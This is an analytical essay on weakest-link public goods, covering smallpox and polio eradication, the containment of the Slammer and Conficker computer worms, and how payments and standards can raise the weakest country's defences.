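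Eliminating smallpox from developing countries cost about $300 million. Other countries and organisations gave about $100 million of this over roughly ten years, and the developing countries paid the rest.

Barrett put the benefit-cost ratio of eradicating smallpox at about 90 to 1 in a 2003 paper and at over 400 to 1 in 2007. *Eradication versus control*, from 2004, shows how a ratio of over 400 to 1 can be calculated. Eradication saved the world about $1.35 billion a year in the costs of vaccination and infection. At a discount rate of 3%, that saving has a present value of $45 billion, which is 450 times the $100 million of international funding. This calculation leaves out the $200 million that the affected countries spent, which amounts to assuming that they would have spent it on controlling smallpox anyway.

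The ratio depends heavily on that assumption and on the discount rate.

| Cost counted | Ratio at 3% | Ratio at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| International funding only ($100 million) | 450 | 270 |
| Total cost ($300 million) | 150 | 90 |

The last figure matches the 2003 ratio, so Barrett probably used the total cost and a 5% rate in that paper. Eradication was an extraordinarily good investment by any of these figures.

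In theory, the money should have been easy to find. The United States alone saved about $150 million a year by no longer having to vaccinate, which has a present value of about $5 billion at a 3% discount rate. It could have paid the whole international cost of eradication and got back 50 times what it spent. Because the United States would have gained even if no other country had contributed, Barrett concludes that eradication must have been a Nash equilibrium.

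Barrett describes the actual financing as "miserly". The United States gave more than any other country, but the campaign met its needs only after other countries, especially Sweden, increased their contributions. Barrett suggests that the United States may have hoped that others would pay, or thought that they ought to because they benefited too. He also suggests that the gains were spread so thinly within each country that nobody lobbied hard for eradication, although nobody opposed it either.

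The second reason seems stronger. Each year of delay cost the United States $150 million, more than the entire international bill, so waiting for other donors made little financial sense. Doubts about whether eradication would work don't fully explain the shortage either, because with a return of 50 to 1, paying the whole bill was worthwhile even at a 3% chance of success. But the savings would come years later, in many separate health budgets, and no minister in 1967 could spend them. The leaders of the campaign later wrote that its success often depended on "fortuitous and unpredictable political developments".

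### Finding cases instead of vaccinating everyone

WHO originally planned to vaccinate at least 80% of the population in every affected country. In December 1966, William Foege, an American doctor working in eastern Nigeria, had too little vaccine for that when an outbreak began. He asked missionaries with radios to report which villages had cases, and his team vaccinated people there and in the places the infection was likely to reach next. The outbreak stopped, and this targeted vaccination gradually became the campaign's main method.

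It works because smallpox is easy to see. Nearly everyone who catches it develops a distinctive rash, people spread it mainly after they fall ill, and vaccination within a few days of exposure can still prevent the disease. If a share p of the population is already immune and tracing prevents a share f of the infections that would otherwise follow, then

R = R0 × (1 − p) × (1 − f).

Suppose R0 is 5. Vaccination alone would have to make 80% of people immune to stop the disease from spreading. If only 60% are immune, R is 2 and the disease keeps spreading. But if tracing prevents more than half of the remaining infections, R falls below one. A country could therefore eliminate smallpox without reaching critical coverage, the threshold in the minimum rule, as long as it could find the cases. This lowered the standard that the weakest countries had to meet.

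Smallpox was endemic in about 30 countries in 1967. Brazil had its last case in 1971, Indonesia in 1972, Pakistan in 1974, India and Bangladesh in 1975, Ethiopia in 1976, and Somalia in 1977. In India, more than 100,000 workers went from house to house looking for cases. Teams in South Asia sometimes vaccinated people by force. War hindered the campaign. Refugees returning after the 1971 war brought smallpox back to Bangladesh, which had already eliminated it, and armed groups in Ethiopia kidnapped health workers.

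A country then had to go at least two years without a case, while health workers kept searching, before an international commission checked the evidence. Smallpox passes from one person to the next in about two weeks, so a hidden chain of infection could have lasted that long only if it went through about 50 rounds of transmission without anyone noticing a rash. The global commission certified eradication in December 1979, and the World Health Assembly declared it in May 1980.

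### Polio in late 2026

When the World Health Assembly voted to eradicate polio in 1988, the disease was paralysing an estimated 350,000 people a year, mostly young children. Wild polio cases have since fallen by more than 99% (Memish and Ahmed, 2026, *To end polio, we must reach children still being missed*). Two of the three types of wild poliovirus have been eradicated, and the third, type 1, remains endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

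| Cases of wild polio | Afghanistan | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 25 | 74 |
| 2025 | 21 | 31 |
| 2026 so far | 42 | 11 |

The Afghan count for 2026 runs to 25 October and comes from a WHO bulletin cited in ABC Color's *Los talibanes vacunan a 12,8 millones de niños contra la polio* (2026). Pakistan's eleventh case is from IANS's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case in 2026 from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (2026), published on 1 December. The 2026 total of at least 53 cases already exceeds the 52 in 2025.

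The polio campaign has repeatedly missed its deadlines since 2000. It is run by the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership that includes WHO, UNICEF, Rotary International and the Gates Foundation. In its action plan for 2026, GPEI (2025) set a target of stopping wild transmission by June 2026, which Afghanistan and Pakistan both missed. Pakistan now hopes to stop it by the end of 2027, according to Arab News' *Japan announces $4.3 million grant for Pakistan’s anti-polio campaign* (2026).

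That rules out the target GPEI had set for certifying the eradication of wild polio, which was also 2027, because certification requires a long period without any virus. Africa's last case of indigenous wild polio was in 2016, and the region received its certificate in 2020.

### The boycott in Kano

In August 2003, the state of Kano in northern Nigeria stopped vaccinating against polio, as did some neighbouring states. Political and religious leaders there said the vaccine contained drugs to make girls infertile. Kano resumed after about eleven months, but the virus from northern Nigeria had begun to spread. By 2006 it had reinfected about 20 previously polio-free countries, some as far away as Yemen and Indonesia.

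The boycott is probably the clearest case of one jurisdiction, a single state, undoing the work of others. Barrett had suggested at the time that this state might be the hardest place in the world to eliminate polio. The outbreaks that followed also had other causes. Imported virus started outbreaks mainly in countries where too few children were protected. Earlier in 2003, a shortage of money had forced the campaign to cancel or postpone some of its work, which may have left more children exposed when the virus arrived.

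WHO had no power to punish Kano or Nigeria. In the polio campaign it relied on publicly naming countries and provinces that fell behind. Since May 2014 it has also treated the international spread of polio as a public health emergency (GPEI, *Public Health Emergency Status*), but that status only allows it to issue recommendations.

Nigeria eventually eliminated wild polio, but persuading a family to accept the vaccine could take far longer than giving a child the two drops. Adepoju (2026), in *The Fight To Save What Polio Eradication Built*, describes how vaccinators won over one family in Bauchi, another northern state. The head of the household believed that illness was God's will and suspected that the foreign vaccine was meant to reduce the local population. The team asked a respected Islamic leader from a nearby community to help, and he talked with the family for several days before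 they agreed to the vaccine.

### Children whom vaccinators cannot reach

The Taliban suspended house-to-house vaccination in Afghanistan in the autumn of 2024. Parents now have to take their children to a mosque or another fixed site, which some cannot do. Vaccinators who went house to house recorded which children they had missed, but at a fixed site they see only the children who come. GPEI also describes a ban on female community workers, especially in the south, as a significant barrier.

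VOA's *Polio vaccination campaign begins in Afghanistan, as cases surge* (2026) quotes a former UNICEF officer who blames the suspension for part of the increase in cases. Afghanistan had only two cases in 2022 and six in 2023, according to VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026). The timing only partly supports this explanation. Cases reached 25 in 2024, when the suspension covered only the last few months, then fell slightly in 2025, the first full year without house visits, before doubling in 2026. The suspension very likely makes elimination harder, but these figures cannot show how many cases it caused.

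Pakistan still allows house-to-house vaccination, but militants attack the teams and have killed more than 200 polio workers and police guards since the 1990s, according to officials quoted in The Independent's *Pakistan's polio cases fell by half in 2025*. On 2 November 2026, gunmen kidnapped four workers in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, the province with nine of the country's eleven cases that year. The next day, attackers there killed two police officers who were on their way to guard a team.

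Officials said that a national campaign in late 2025 reached more than 98% of its target of 45 million children. That could still leave up to 900,000 children unreached, and they live disproportionately in areas where the virus still circulates. The true number may be higher, because vaccinators mark each vaccinated child's finger with ink, and GPEI lists fake finger-marking among the problems it wants to prevent.

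### When the vaccine starts the outbreak

The oral polio vaccine contains a weakened live virus, which vaccinated children can pass on to others. This usually helps, because it immunises some children whom vaccinators missed. But where low vaccination coverage leaves many children unprotected, the vaccine virus can keep spreading and mutating until it can paralyse people again.

Most of these outbreaks involve type 2 virus, whose wild form was last seen in 1999. In April 2016, 155 countries and territories switched within two weeks to an oral vaccine without type 2. Despite this coordination, the switch failed to stop the outbreaks, because vaccine-derived type 2 virus was already circulating in places with low coverage and children born after the switch had little immunity to it. Health workers then had to fight the outbreaks with live type 2 vaccine, which sometimes started new ones. Type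 2 has paralysed more than 3,000 people since the switch. A newer version of the vaccine, in use since 2021, is less likely to regain the ability to cause paralysis.

Barrett has analysed the last stage of this problem, when wild polio is gone and each country has to decide whether to stop using the live vaccine. Suppose there are two countries, A and B. A country that keeps using the vaccine has a loss of 3, which includes the rare cases of paralysis that the vaccine causes. If A stops while B continues, A's children gradually lose their protection, and A has an expected loss of 5 from B's vaccine virus. The table shows A's expected loss.

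| | B stops | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0 | 5 |
| A carries on | 3 | 3 |

A should stop vaccinating only if it thinks B is more than 40% likely to stop, and the same is true of B. This is another assurance game, except that here each country fears the other will keep vaccinating. If any one of 194 other countries could cause the whole loss, A would need to be almost sure that each of them would stop, like a player in a large minimum-effort group who depends on everyone else's effort.

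A country can protect itself by switching to the inactivated vaccine, which contains killed virus and cannot start an outbreak. It has to be injected, costs more and prevents paralysis better than it prevents silent infection. Rich countries already use it, which gives them something like Brooks's inner dyke. But in 2022, vaccine-derived virus paralysed an unvaccinated man in New York State.

The 2016 switch suggests that getting governments to stop using live vaccine at the same time may be easier than making it safe for them to stop. The vaccine would have to remain available for emergencies, and any country with an outbreak would have good reason to use it.

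### Biology, money, access and consent

Polio is harder to eradicate than smallpox mainly because most infections are invisible. Only about one in 200 causes paralysis, according to Outlook Business' *Vaccination And Surveillance Must Go Hand In Hand To Keep India Polio-Free*. At that rate, there is a 61% chance (0.995^100) that 100 infections cause no paralysis, and it takes about 600 infections to be 95% sure of at least one paralytic case. The 53 wild cases in 2026 therefore represent roughly 10,000 infections. Foege's method is little use when health workers cannot tell whom to trace, although they can detect the virus in sewage.

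The vaccines also differ. Freeze-dried smallpox vaccine survived for weeks in tropical heat, one dose usually worked, and the vaccination left a scar that inspectors could check years later. Oral polio vaccine has to stay cold and leaves no scar. In parts of northern India, researchers estimated that a dose of the older version protected only about one child in ten against type 1 polio. At that rate, seven doses each would protect about half the children, and 22 would protect 90%. Teams therefore have to keep returning to the same homes, which Memish and Ahmed say frustrates families who lack other basic services.

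India had its last case of wild polio in 2011, after vaccination campaigns that repeatedly reached almost every child. Biology explains why eradicating polio is taking much longer and costing much more than eradicating smallpox did, but it doesn't explain why Afghanistan and Pakistan are the last two countries where wild polio is still endemic.

Lack of money doesn't explain this well either. GPEI's budget for 2026 alone is $786 million. The whole smallpox campaign cost about $300 million, and although a dollar bought several times as much then, that sum was spread over ten years. Polio eradication also had a constituency, which smallpox eradication lacked. Barrett notes that Rotary and other foundations paid part of the cost and pressed governments to pay more.

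Recent funding cuts still matter, but mostly outside Afghanistan and Pakistan. GPEI's 2026 budget is 30% smaller than it had planned. Funding for Afghanistan and Pakistan fell by 18%, but GPEI says they largely made up for this by working more efficiently. Responding to Britain's decision to end its contributions, GPEI said the overall cuts fell especially on surveillance and outbreak response. *World Polio Day* (Ake, 2026) quotes WHO's regional director for Africa as saying that extra vaccination rounds against a type 2 outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had no funding.

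The long-term finances are less bleak. In October 2025, GPEI (2025) put the funding shortfall for its 2022 to 2029 strategy at $1.7 billion. Donors at a meeting in Abu Dhabi then committed $1.9 billion, about $1.2 billion of it new, according to GPEI's *Meeting minutes of the Polio Oversight Board* (2025). If they all pay, the gap would shrink to roughly $500 million, not counting any later withdrawals such as Britain's.

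Access and consent best explain where the last reservoirs are. The two are hard to separate because the people who control a territory can refuse on behalf of everyone in it. Many parents in these areas want the vaccine but live under authorities or militants who keep vaccinators away, while others refuse it themselves. The campaign's independent monitoring board sees a persistent perception that eradication is something the West wants, according to Dawn's *Global polio watchdog calls for ‘fresh thinking’ and ‘country ownership’*. The CIA made this suspicion harder to counter when it used a sham hepatitis vaccination programme in Pakistan during its hunt for Osama bin Laden.

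Rinderpest, a viral disease that killed huge numbers of cattle and buffalo, is a useful check on this explanation. Some of its last reservoirs were in war-torn parts of Sudan and Somalia. Scientists developed a vaccine that could survive for weeks without refrigeration, and programmes trained local herders to give it where outside vets could not safely work. The herders could see rinderpest killing their animals and wanted the vaccine. The last known outbreak was in Kenya in 2001, and international organisations declared the disease eradicated ten years later. Insecurity therefore need not prevent eradication if local people can deliver the vaccine themselves and want to. Polio paralyses few of the children it infects, so parents see less evidence that their children need the vaccine.

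### Should the world settle for control?

In 2006, two leading figures in smallpox eradication, Isao Arita and Frank Fenner, wrote with a colleague that the world should give up on eradicating polio and aim to control it instead. Each missed deadline has strengthened their case. GPEI's 2026 budget is nearly $15 million for each case of wild polio that year, and the same money could save many lives if spent on other diseases. But the budget also pays for fighting vaccine-derived outbreaks and preventing cases that would occur if the campaign stopped, which the cost per case doesn't take into account.

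Barrett had argued two years earlier that very tight control makes little economic sense if eradication is possible. Keeping polio at a few dozen cases a year requires nearly as much vaccination as eradicating it, and the cost never ends, whereas a little more effort would allow vaccination to stop. The best policy is therefore either eradication or fairly loose control, which would leave many more children paralysed. On this reasoning, the campaign has been in the most expensive position for more than two decades, because it has kept cases very low without eradicating polio.

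Barrett also argued that eradication gives rich countries a reason to pay. Once they have eliminated a disease at home, helping poor countries control it is mostly aid, but eradicating it would save them the cost of their own vaccinations. For polio, he cited savings of $1.5 billion a year worldwide and $230 million for the United States.

The argument depends on eradication being feasible and on vaccination stopping afterwards, and both are now open to question. Suppose success takes five more years at $1 billion a year, and countries keep using inactivated vaccine for another ten years as a precaution. At a discount rate of 3%, the campaign costs $4.6 billion and the savings are worth about $32 billion. Finishing is then a good investment if the chance of success is better than about one in seven.

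That seems a reasonable bet if the Taliban allow house visits again and vaccinators can work safely in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, but a much worse one if neither happens. If countries decide they can never safely stop vaccinating, most of the $32 billion disappears, and the case for eradication has to rest on the children it would save from paralysis.

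## What has stopping computer worms required?

Vaccinators who found a smallpox case often had time to protect the people around the patient, but a computer worm can reach most of its possible victims in minutes. Smallpox and worms both spread exponentially at first, but a worm's hosts are much more alike, since all machines running the same version of a program have the same flaws. An infected machine keeps spreading the worm until somebody cleans it or switches it off. Borders hardly slow a worm, because it can reach a machine on another continent in a fraction of a second.

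Defenders have some advantages too. A patch costs almost nothing to copy, while every dose of vaccine costs money to make and deliver. Owners can also wipe an infected machine and reinstall its software.

### Ten minutes in January 2003

In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) warned that attackers could rapidly gain control of vast numbers of machines. On 25 January 2003, the Slammer worm spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software, for which Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) tracked the worm by recording traffic to unused addresses, and reported in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

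The standard model of an epidemic explains the speed. Suppose that N machines are vulnerable and each infected machine tries r random addresses a second. The internet had about 4.3 billion (2^32) possible addresses, so an infected machine at first finds victims at a rate of

β = r × N / 2^32 per second.

If i is the share of vulnerable machines that already have the worm, it grows at the rate

di/dt = β × i × (1 − i).

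Early in the outbreak, i doubles about every 0.69/β seconds. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines, and each initially tried an average of about 4,000 addresses a second. At that rate, an infected machine would find a new victim about every 14 seconds, and the number of infections would double about every 10 seconds. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), the first report on the worm, gave a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. The slightly faster rate makes sense because 75,000 is a minimum, and more vulnerable machines would shorten the doubling time.

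If Slammer infections had kept doubling every 8.5 seconds, one would have become 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. In practice, the worm's spread slowed because its own traffic filled parts of the network. After about three minutes, infected machines were trying 55 million addresses a second. Slammer carried no instructions to do damage, but the traffic alone contributed to cancelled flights and put cash machines out of action.

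Within an hour, many network operators were blocking Slammer's traffic. The worm was unusually easy to block because its messages were distinctive and used a channel that few important services needed. The filters relieved the congestion but came too late to prevent infections. Only near-complete patching in advance could have done that. Even if owners had cleaned every infected machine within an hour, R0 would have been about 250 at Slammer's early speed, which implies a critical coverage of 99.6%.

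About 43% of the unpatched machines that Moore and colleagues recorded were in the United States and 12% were in South Korea, so they were not mainly in poor countries.

### How much of the internet has to filter

If patching will always be incomplete, the remaining option is to block a worm's traffic while the worm spreads. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues used simulations to estimate how fast and how widespread such blocking would have to be. They based the simulations on Code Red, a worm that infected almost 360,000 machines in July 2001, and assumed that each infected machine tried ten addresses a second. They counted a defence as fully effective if, in at least 95% of simulated outbreaks, it kept infections to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours.

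The paper compared two methods of stopping a worm, assuming at first that every network took part. The first method, refusing all traffic from machines known to have the worm, worked only if the networks blocked each machine within 20 minutes of its infection. An infected machine needed about 20 minutes on average to find its next victim, so faster blocking meant that each infected machine infected fewer than one other on average. The second method, recognising the worm's code and blocking any message that contains it, allowed a delay of up to two hours because networks can use a single description of the code to block every copy at once. This method would fail against a worm that kept changing its code.

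Faster worms leave much less time to respond. If each infected machine tries 100 addresses a second, keeping infections to 10% requires a response within 3 minutes by the first method or 18 minutes by the second. At 1,000 addresses a second, even the second method has to work within about two minutes, which is too short for anyone to organise a response by telephone and email. Slammer had fewer potential victims than Code Red but searched so much faster that it would have spread about as quickly as a version of Code Red that tried 830 addresses a second.

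In the next simulations, only some networks took part. With a worm as slow as Code Red and a two-hour response, the worm still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines when 75% of networks filtered traffic at their edges. But when the 40 best-connected internet providers filtered everything that passed through them, infections stayed below 5%. Large providers carry other networks' traffic, so one of them can protect many customers who do nothing.

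Even a much larger group of providers could not contain faster worms. The 100 best-connected providers could block 99.7% of the routes between networks and 98.9% of those between individual vulnerable machines. Yet a worm trying 100 addresses a second infected at least 18% of machines within a day, however quickly the providers reacted. By a rough calculation, the number of machines infected by such a worm doubles about every 90 seconds without filtering, and every two hours or so if about 1% of its attempts get through. That still allows about 11 doublings in a day.

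Each large provider that filters slows the worm and gives owners more time to patch, so containment is not a strict weakest-link good. Contributions also differ in size, so it isn't a simple sum: 100 large providers achieved more than 5,000 ordinary networks did. Containing a fast worm, though, requires almost everyone to take part. Gaps also matter inside organisations. In 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya spread through whole companies from single entry points.

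### Conficker and the domain names

The Slammer outbreak was over before anyone could organise against it. Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, stayed on millions of machines, ready to receive instructions, so its opponents had months to act. The fullest account is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security and based on interviews with 15 members of the group that fought the worm.

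On 23 October 2008, four weeks before the Conficker worm appeared, Microsoft issued a patch for the flaw that the worm exploited. In January 2009, one security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch. Many people with counterfeit copies of Windows did not install updates, and the Rendon Group suggests that this may be one reason infections were later concentrated in countries such as India and Brazil.

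Every day, each infected machine calculated a list of random-looking domain names and tried to contact them. The worm's author could calculate the same list, register one of the names and leave new instructions there. Infected machines accepted only instructions with the author's digital signature, so nobody else could register a name and make the worm remove itself. But once experts worked out how the worm produced its list, they could register the names first and direct the machines to harmless servers, which also helped them count infections.

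The security company FireEye had used this method against Srizbi, another network of infected machines, in late 2008. The company kept the criminals out for about two weeks, but then it could no longer afford the registrations and the criminals regained control.

At first, much of the work against Conficker also depended on one small company. Piscitello (2010), in *Conficker Summary and Review*, describes how Support Intelligence was registering 500 of the worm's domain names a day, initially at its own expense. In late January, Microsoft asked for help from Neustar, which ran the .biz domain. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, agreed to waive its fees. The main participants met in Atlanta on 3 February, and on 12 February Microsoft announced what became the Conficker Working Group. By then the group had registered every name the worm would use for the next ten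 days.

The author responded by making the task much larger.

| Version | Appeared | Names generated per day | Names each machine tried per day | Top-level domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | November 2008 | 250 | 250 | 5 |
| B | December 2008 | 250 | 250 | 8 |
| C | February 2009 | 50,000 | 500 | 110 |

A top-level domain is the last part of an internet address, such as .com or .cn, and each has a registry that controls the names under it. Three companies ran all five top-level domains used by version A. Version B added China's, and the Chinese authorities agreed to help sooner than the group had expected. Version C used the domains of more than 100 countries and territories. It would begin contacting them on 1 April, which left the group less than three weeks to organise the blocking.

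ICANN had never tried to reach all the national registries in an emergency and had to use whatever contacts it could find. Some registries wanted a court order before blocking certain names, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. A few said their national rules did not allow what the group asked, but the vast majority cooperated.

### How close it came to a weakest-link good

With versions A and B, a single missed domain name could give the author access to every infected machine that was online. With version C, each machine tried only 1% of the day's names, so one missed name would have given the author access to about 1% of machines. But if each of the 110 registries controlled an equal share of the names, one registry's refusal to block its share would have left about 450 names open every day. The author could have registered them all and reached 99% of machines in a day, whatever the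 other 109 registries did.

In March 2009 the group failed to register two domain names, or three according to another passage of the review, and more machines upgraded from version B to version C. Nearly a million machines upgraded in all. The group now needed near-perfect work every day from volunteers, many of whom had other full-time jobs.

Blocking the worm's domain names also required care to avoid harming other people, because its random names sometimes matched real websites. One belonged to Southwest Airlines, which had to redirect the site's traffic before 13 March, when millions of infected machines were due to contact it.

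Nothing happened on 1 April, but a week later the worm's author sent an update directly from one infected machine to another, a method that version C had introduced. The update installed a program for sending spam and one that tried to sell fake antivirus software. Even perfect cooperation by the registries would not have prevented this, so the weakest-link rule applied to only one of the author's two ways of reaching version C. The rule remained more important for versions A and B, which were on far more machines.

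All but one of the people interviewed considered the group at least a qualified success at slowing the worm or preventing a major attack. They were judging their own work, and they commented on a draft of the review. The Rendon Group says that the worm's author did not seem to have tried very hard and may have been frightened off by publicity. But he rewrote the worm twice after the defenders began blocking names, which suggests that the blocking hindered him.

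Cleaning up the infected machines went much worse. A year after Conficker appeared, versions A and B were still on between 5 and 13 million computers. Some members of the Conficker Working Group called this part of the effort an "absolute failure". Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the group's materials, reports over 12,000 networks with infected addresses a day. Each machine an owner cleaned made the worm author's network smaller, so cleaning was close to a summation good.

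Other parts of the defence needed only one good contribution. Microsoft's patch could protect every compatible machine that installed it. SRI International, a research institute, published an analysis of version C by 8 March, and everyone could use it. Several members said the analysis would have come far too late if it had taken six months.

The group did better at blocking names, which needed almost every registry to take part, than at cleaning infected computers, where every contribution helped. It had only about 110 registries to persuade, and it could contact each one and tell it exactly which names to block. In the experiments by Carlsson and colleagues, groups of ten also did well under the weakest-link rule when they could make pledges and knew how much was enough. Cleaning required action from millions of owners, most of whom probably did not know they had the worm and would have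 noticed little benefit from removing it.

The cooperation was also hard to sustain. Nearly all the national registries agreed to block names until the end of 2009, but some later stopped blocking version C's names. Several had found the work expensive even without fees. Piscitello concludes that blocking names "does not scale", because a worm's author can always add more names and more registries. The members disagreed about whether they could have handled two worms like Conficker at once, and one thought that another criminal network, Zeus, had grown so large because everyone was busy with Conficker.

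### From emergency teams to a public health system

Organised responses to worms date from November 1988, when Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that infected several thousand machines, a substantial part of the internet at the time. Administrators at different universities worked out how to stop it, but the worm had disrupted the network they normally used to communicate. Within weeks, the US Defense Department's research agency funded a coordination centre, now known as CERT-CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. Other countries, companies and universities created similar teams, and in 1990 some of them founded an international forum, FIRST, to share information.

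These teams collect reports, analyse attacks and tell people what to do. One team's good analysis can help everybody, but a team usually can't force owners to patch their machines or registries to block domain names. It also can't help much if the people it contacts don't answer. After Conficker, ICANN began identifying a security contact at every national registry, which takes little effort and strengthens the weakest links before an emergency.

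Official teams played a limited role against Conficker. CERT-CC asked Neustar for help early on, but members of US-CERT, the American government's team, joined the working group's mailing list only in mid-March. One member of the working group described the government's contribution as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". Members disagreed about whether the government should have done more. Some thought American leadership would have made international cooperation harder by politicising it.

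In *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity*, Dykstra and Yurcik (2026) want a much larger role for government. They propose a Cyber Public Health System for the United States, which would set common definitions, collect reports of attacks, test which defences work and coordinate the response to major incidents. They argue that security, like vaccination, is a public good, so private organisations spend too little on it.

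The comparison between public health and computer security is imperfect. Health officials can count measles cases because they agree on what a case is and which population they are studying. In computing, the population could be people, devices, accounts or organisations, and experts often cannot tell how an attack spread. Defenders against the Conficker worm had unusually good data, because infected machines kept contacting servers the defenders ran, yet their estimates still ranged from 5 to 13 million infected machines.

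Dykstra and Yurcik think defenders have one advantage over doctors because they can wipe a machine, restart it and quickly test another measure. But wiping a machine does not always end the harm. Nobody can take back stolen data, and Conficker reinfected some hospital equipment through USB drives after technicians had cleaned it.

Varian showed that the amount of free riding depends on how separate efforts combine, so knowing that security is a public good is not enough to predict how much organisations will underinvest or to decide where a government should spend money. A bank that improves its defences may force attackers to develop better methods, as Dykstra and Yurcik suggest, but it may also send them to a bank with weaker defences.

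Public health agencies mostly deal with threats that take days or weeks to spread and cannot study the defences against them. Conficker's author followed the defenders' work closely and changed the worm in response, so publishing detailed data on weaknesses could help the next attacker. Reporting would be too slow to stop a worm like Slammer once it was spreading, but it could show beforehand which machines still lacked the patch.

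A national system would help most with cleaning infected machines, the part of the defence that failed against Conficker. A government could require internet providers to tell customers about infections, or pay for the cleaning that no company had enough reason to fund. But it would have no authority over infected machines in other countries, or over most of the registries that had to block version C, which were also abroad.

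## How have weak jurisdictions been brought up to a common standard?

No government can order another country to vaccinate its children or clean up its infected computers. Countries whose safety depends on a weaker one have instead paid it, inspected it, cut off its access to something it values, watched for outbreaks it might hide, or signed treaties that take effect only if enough others join.

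### Paying the weakest country

In an example with ten countries, each would gain 5 from eradicating a disease. Elimination would cost nine of them 3 each and the tenth 8, so the tenth refuses and all ten net nothing. The nine could end the deadlock by paying the tenth 4 in total. The tenth would then net 5 − 8 + 4 = 1, while each of the nine would pay about 0.44 and net about 1.56. Any total payment between 3 and 18 would leave all ten better off.

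The nine still have to raise the money, and only the total matters. If one of them refuses, the other eight can cover the 4 by paying 0.5 each and still net 1.5, while the refuser nets 2. So each has some reason to free ride on the others' payments, even though nobody can free ride on eradication itself. In one of Arce and Sandler's examples, a country nets 1 if it contributes alone, 2 if both countries contribute, and 3 if only the other does. If each contributes half the time without knowing the other's choice, neither contributes in a quarter of cases. An institution can prevent this by telling each country in advance what to contribute. WHO does this with its membership dues, which follow a fixed scale based mainly on national income, but most of its money comes from voluntary contributions.

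Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, worked out when an agreement with payments is stable, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider by joining. In their model, countries first decide whether to join. The members then choose the level of defence that is best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses the level that is best for itself.

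Without transfers between countries, no agreement that raises the level of defence is stable, because it has to include the country that wants the least defence, and that country does better outside. With transfers, at least one stable agreement always improves on separate decisions. Each member gets what it would have had by leaving, plus a share of the surplus. For example, in Varian's model with costs of 4 for country A and 12 for country B, moving from 40% effort to the best joint level of 60% raised A's net gain by 1.2 and lowered B's by 0.4. If A pays B 0.8, each ends up 0.4 better off.

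An agreement that includes every country is harder to sustain, and how likely it is to last depends on how the countries differ. The table shows the results of applying Caparrós and Finus's test to Varian's model, using two groups of five countries whose costs average 8.

| | One country far behind | One country far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Costs of the five countries | 16, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 4 |
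| Level they reach separately | 20% | 55% |
| Best joint level | 60% | 60% |
| Combined gain from the best joint level | 8.0 | 0.125 |
| Can transfers keep all five in? | No | Yes |

In the first group, the country with a cost of 16 would need 1.6 to stay. If one of the other four left, the remaining members would lower their joint level only from 60% to 57.5%, and the country that left would lose less than 0.06. The four would therefore pay less than 0.23 in total before leaving became more attractive. In the second group, the low-cost country would lose 0.225 by leaving, because the level would drop back to 55%, and the other four need only 0.1 in total to stay.

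This result is discouraging because the agreement fails where there is 64 times as much to gain. Caparrós and Finus find the same conflict more generally: transfers work best when no country lags far behind and one has a much stronger interest than the rest, but the gains from cooperation are larger when one country is very weak. In the case of smallpox, the United States had a strong enough interest to pay for everybody, but the money still came slowly.

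### Money or help in kind

Donors can send cash or send vaccine, equipment and trained staff. Caparrós and Finus describe a 2002 model by Vicary and Sandler that compares the two. Cash adds to the recipient's income, and the recipient decides how much of it to spend on defence. Cash has an advantage if the recipient can buy defence more cheaply than the donor can.

Suppose a donor has $100 million to give, and the recipient would spend $20 million of any cash on disease control and the rest on schools and roads. Help in kind would all go to disease control. But if foreign teams cost four times as much as local ones, the $100 million achieves only what $25 million would buy locally, barely more than cash would. If they cost ten times as much, cash achieves twice as much as help in kind. So cash is better if the government wants better defences and can buy them cheaply. If it has other priorities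 or cannot buy what it needs, help in kind is better.

Caparrós and Finus point out that help in kind effectively turns a weakest-link good into a summation good, since a donor can add directly to the smallest contribution. That is the main advantage of such help, but a government that receives free vaccine may stop buying its own. Donors also cannot ship some of what a defence needs, such as parents' consent or safe roads.

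Payments can also reward neglect. If the tenth country's true cost were 4 rather than 8, it would take part without any payment and net 1. By claiming a cost of 8 and holding out, it could collect 4 and net 5. Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccination in poor countries, had a similar problem when it paid governments $20 for each additional child they reported vaccinating against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. In 2008, Stephen Lim and colleagues at the University of Washington compared those reports with household surveys and estimated that 7.4 million additional children had been vaccinated, not the 13.9 million reported. The payments may well have raised coverage, but they also gave governments a financial reason to exaggerate.

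Underpayment is probably the bigger problem now. Governments set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank in 2022 to pay for surveillance, laboratories and health staff in poorer countries. WHO and the World Bank had estimated that preparing for pandemics would take an extra $10.5 billion a year in international finance. The Fund awarded about $885 million in its first two rounds of grants, in 2023 and 2024, or roughly 4% of the estimated need for two years. Its grants are also meant to attract money from governments and development banks, but they would have to attract about $20 billion to close that gap.

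### A standard and somebody to check it

Countries can also agree on a minimum level of defence that each must reach. Varian shows that such a minimum suits weakest-link goods better than strict liability, which makes a party pay for the damage from a failure however careful it has been.

If A had to cover all of B's losses whenever the defence failed, B would have no reason to make any effort. That may do no harm if the defence depends on the sum of their efforts, because A can do all the work if its costs are lower, but under the weakest-link rule B's lack of effort ruins the defence. Varian's alternative is a negligence rule, under which a court sets a level of due care and a party pays for the other's losses only if its own effort was below that level.

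With the same costs of 4 and 12, the court would set the standard at 60%. If both countries meet it, B nets 1.2. If B stays at 40%, the defence fails 36% of the time, and B must pay A 10 each time. These payments reduce B's net gain from 1.6 to −2.0, so B does better by meeting the standard.

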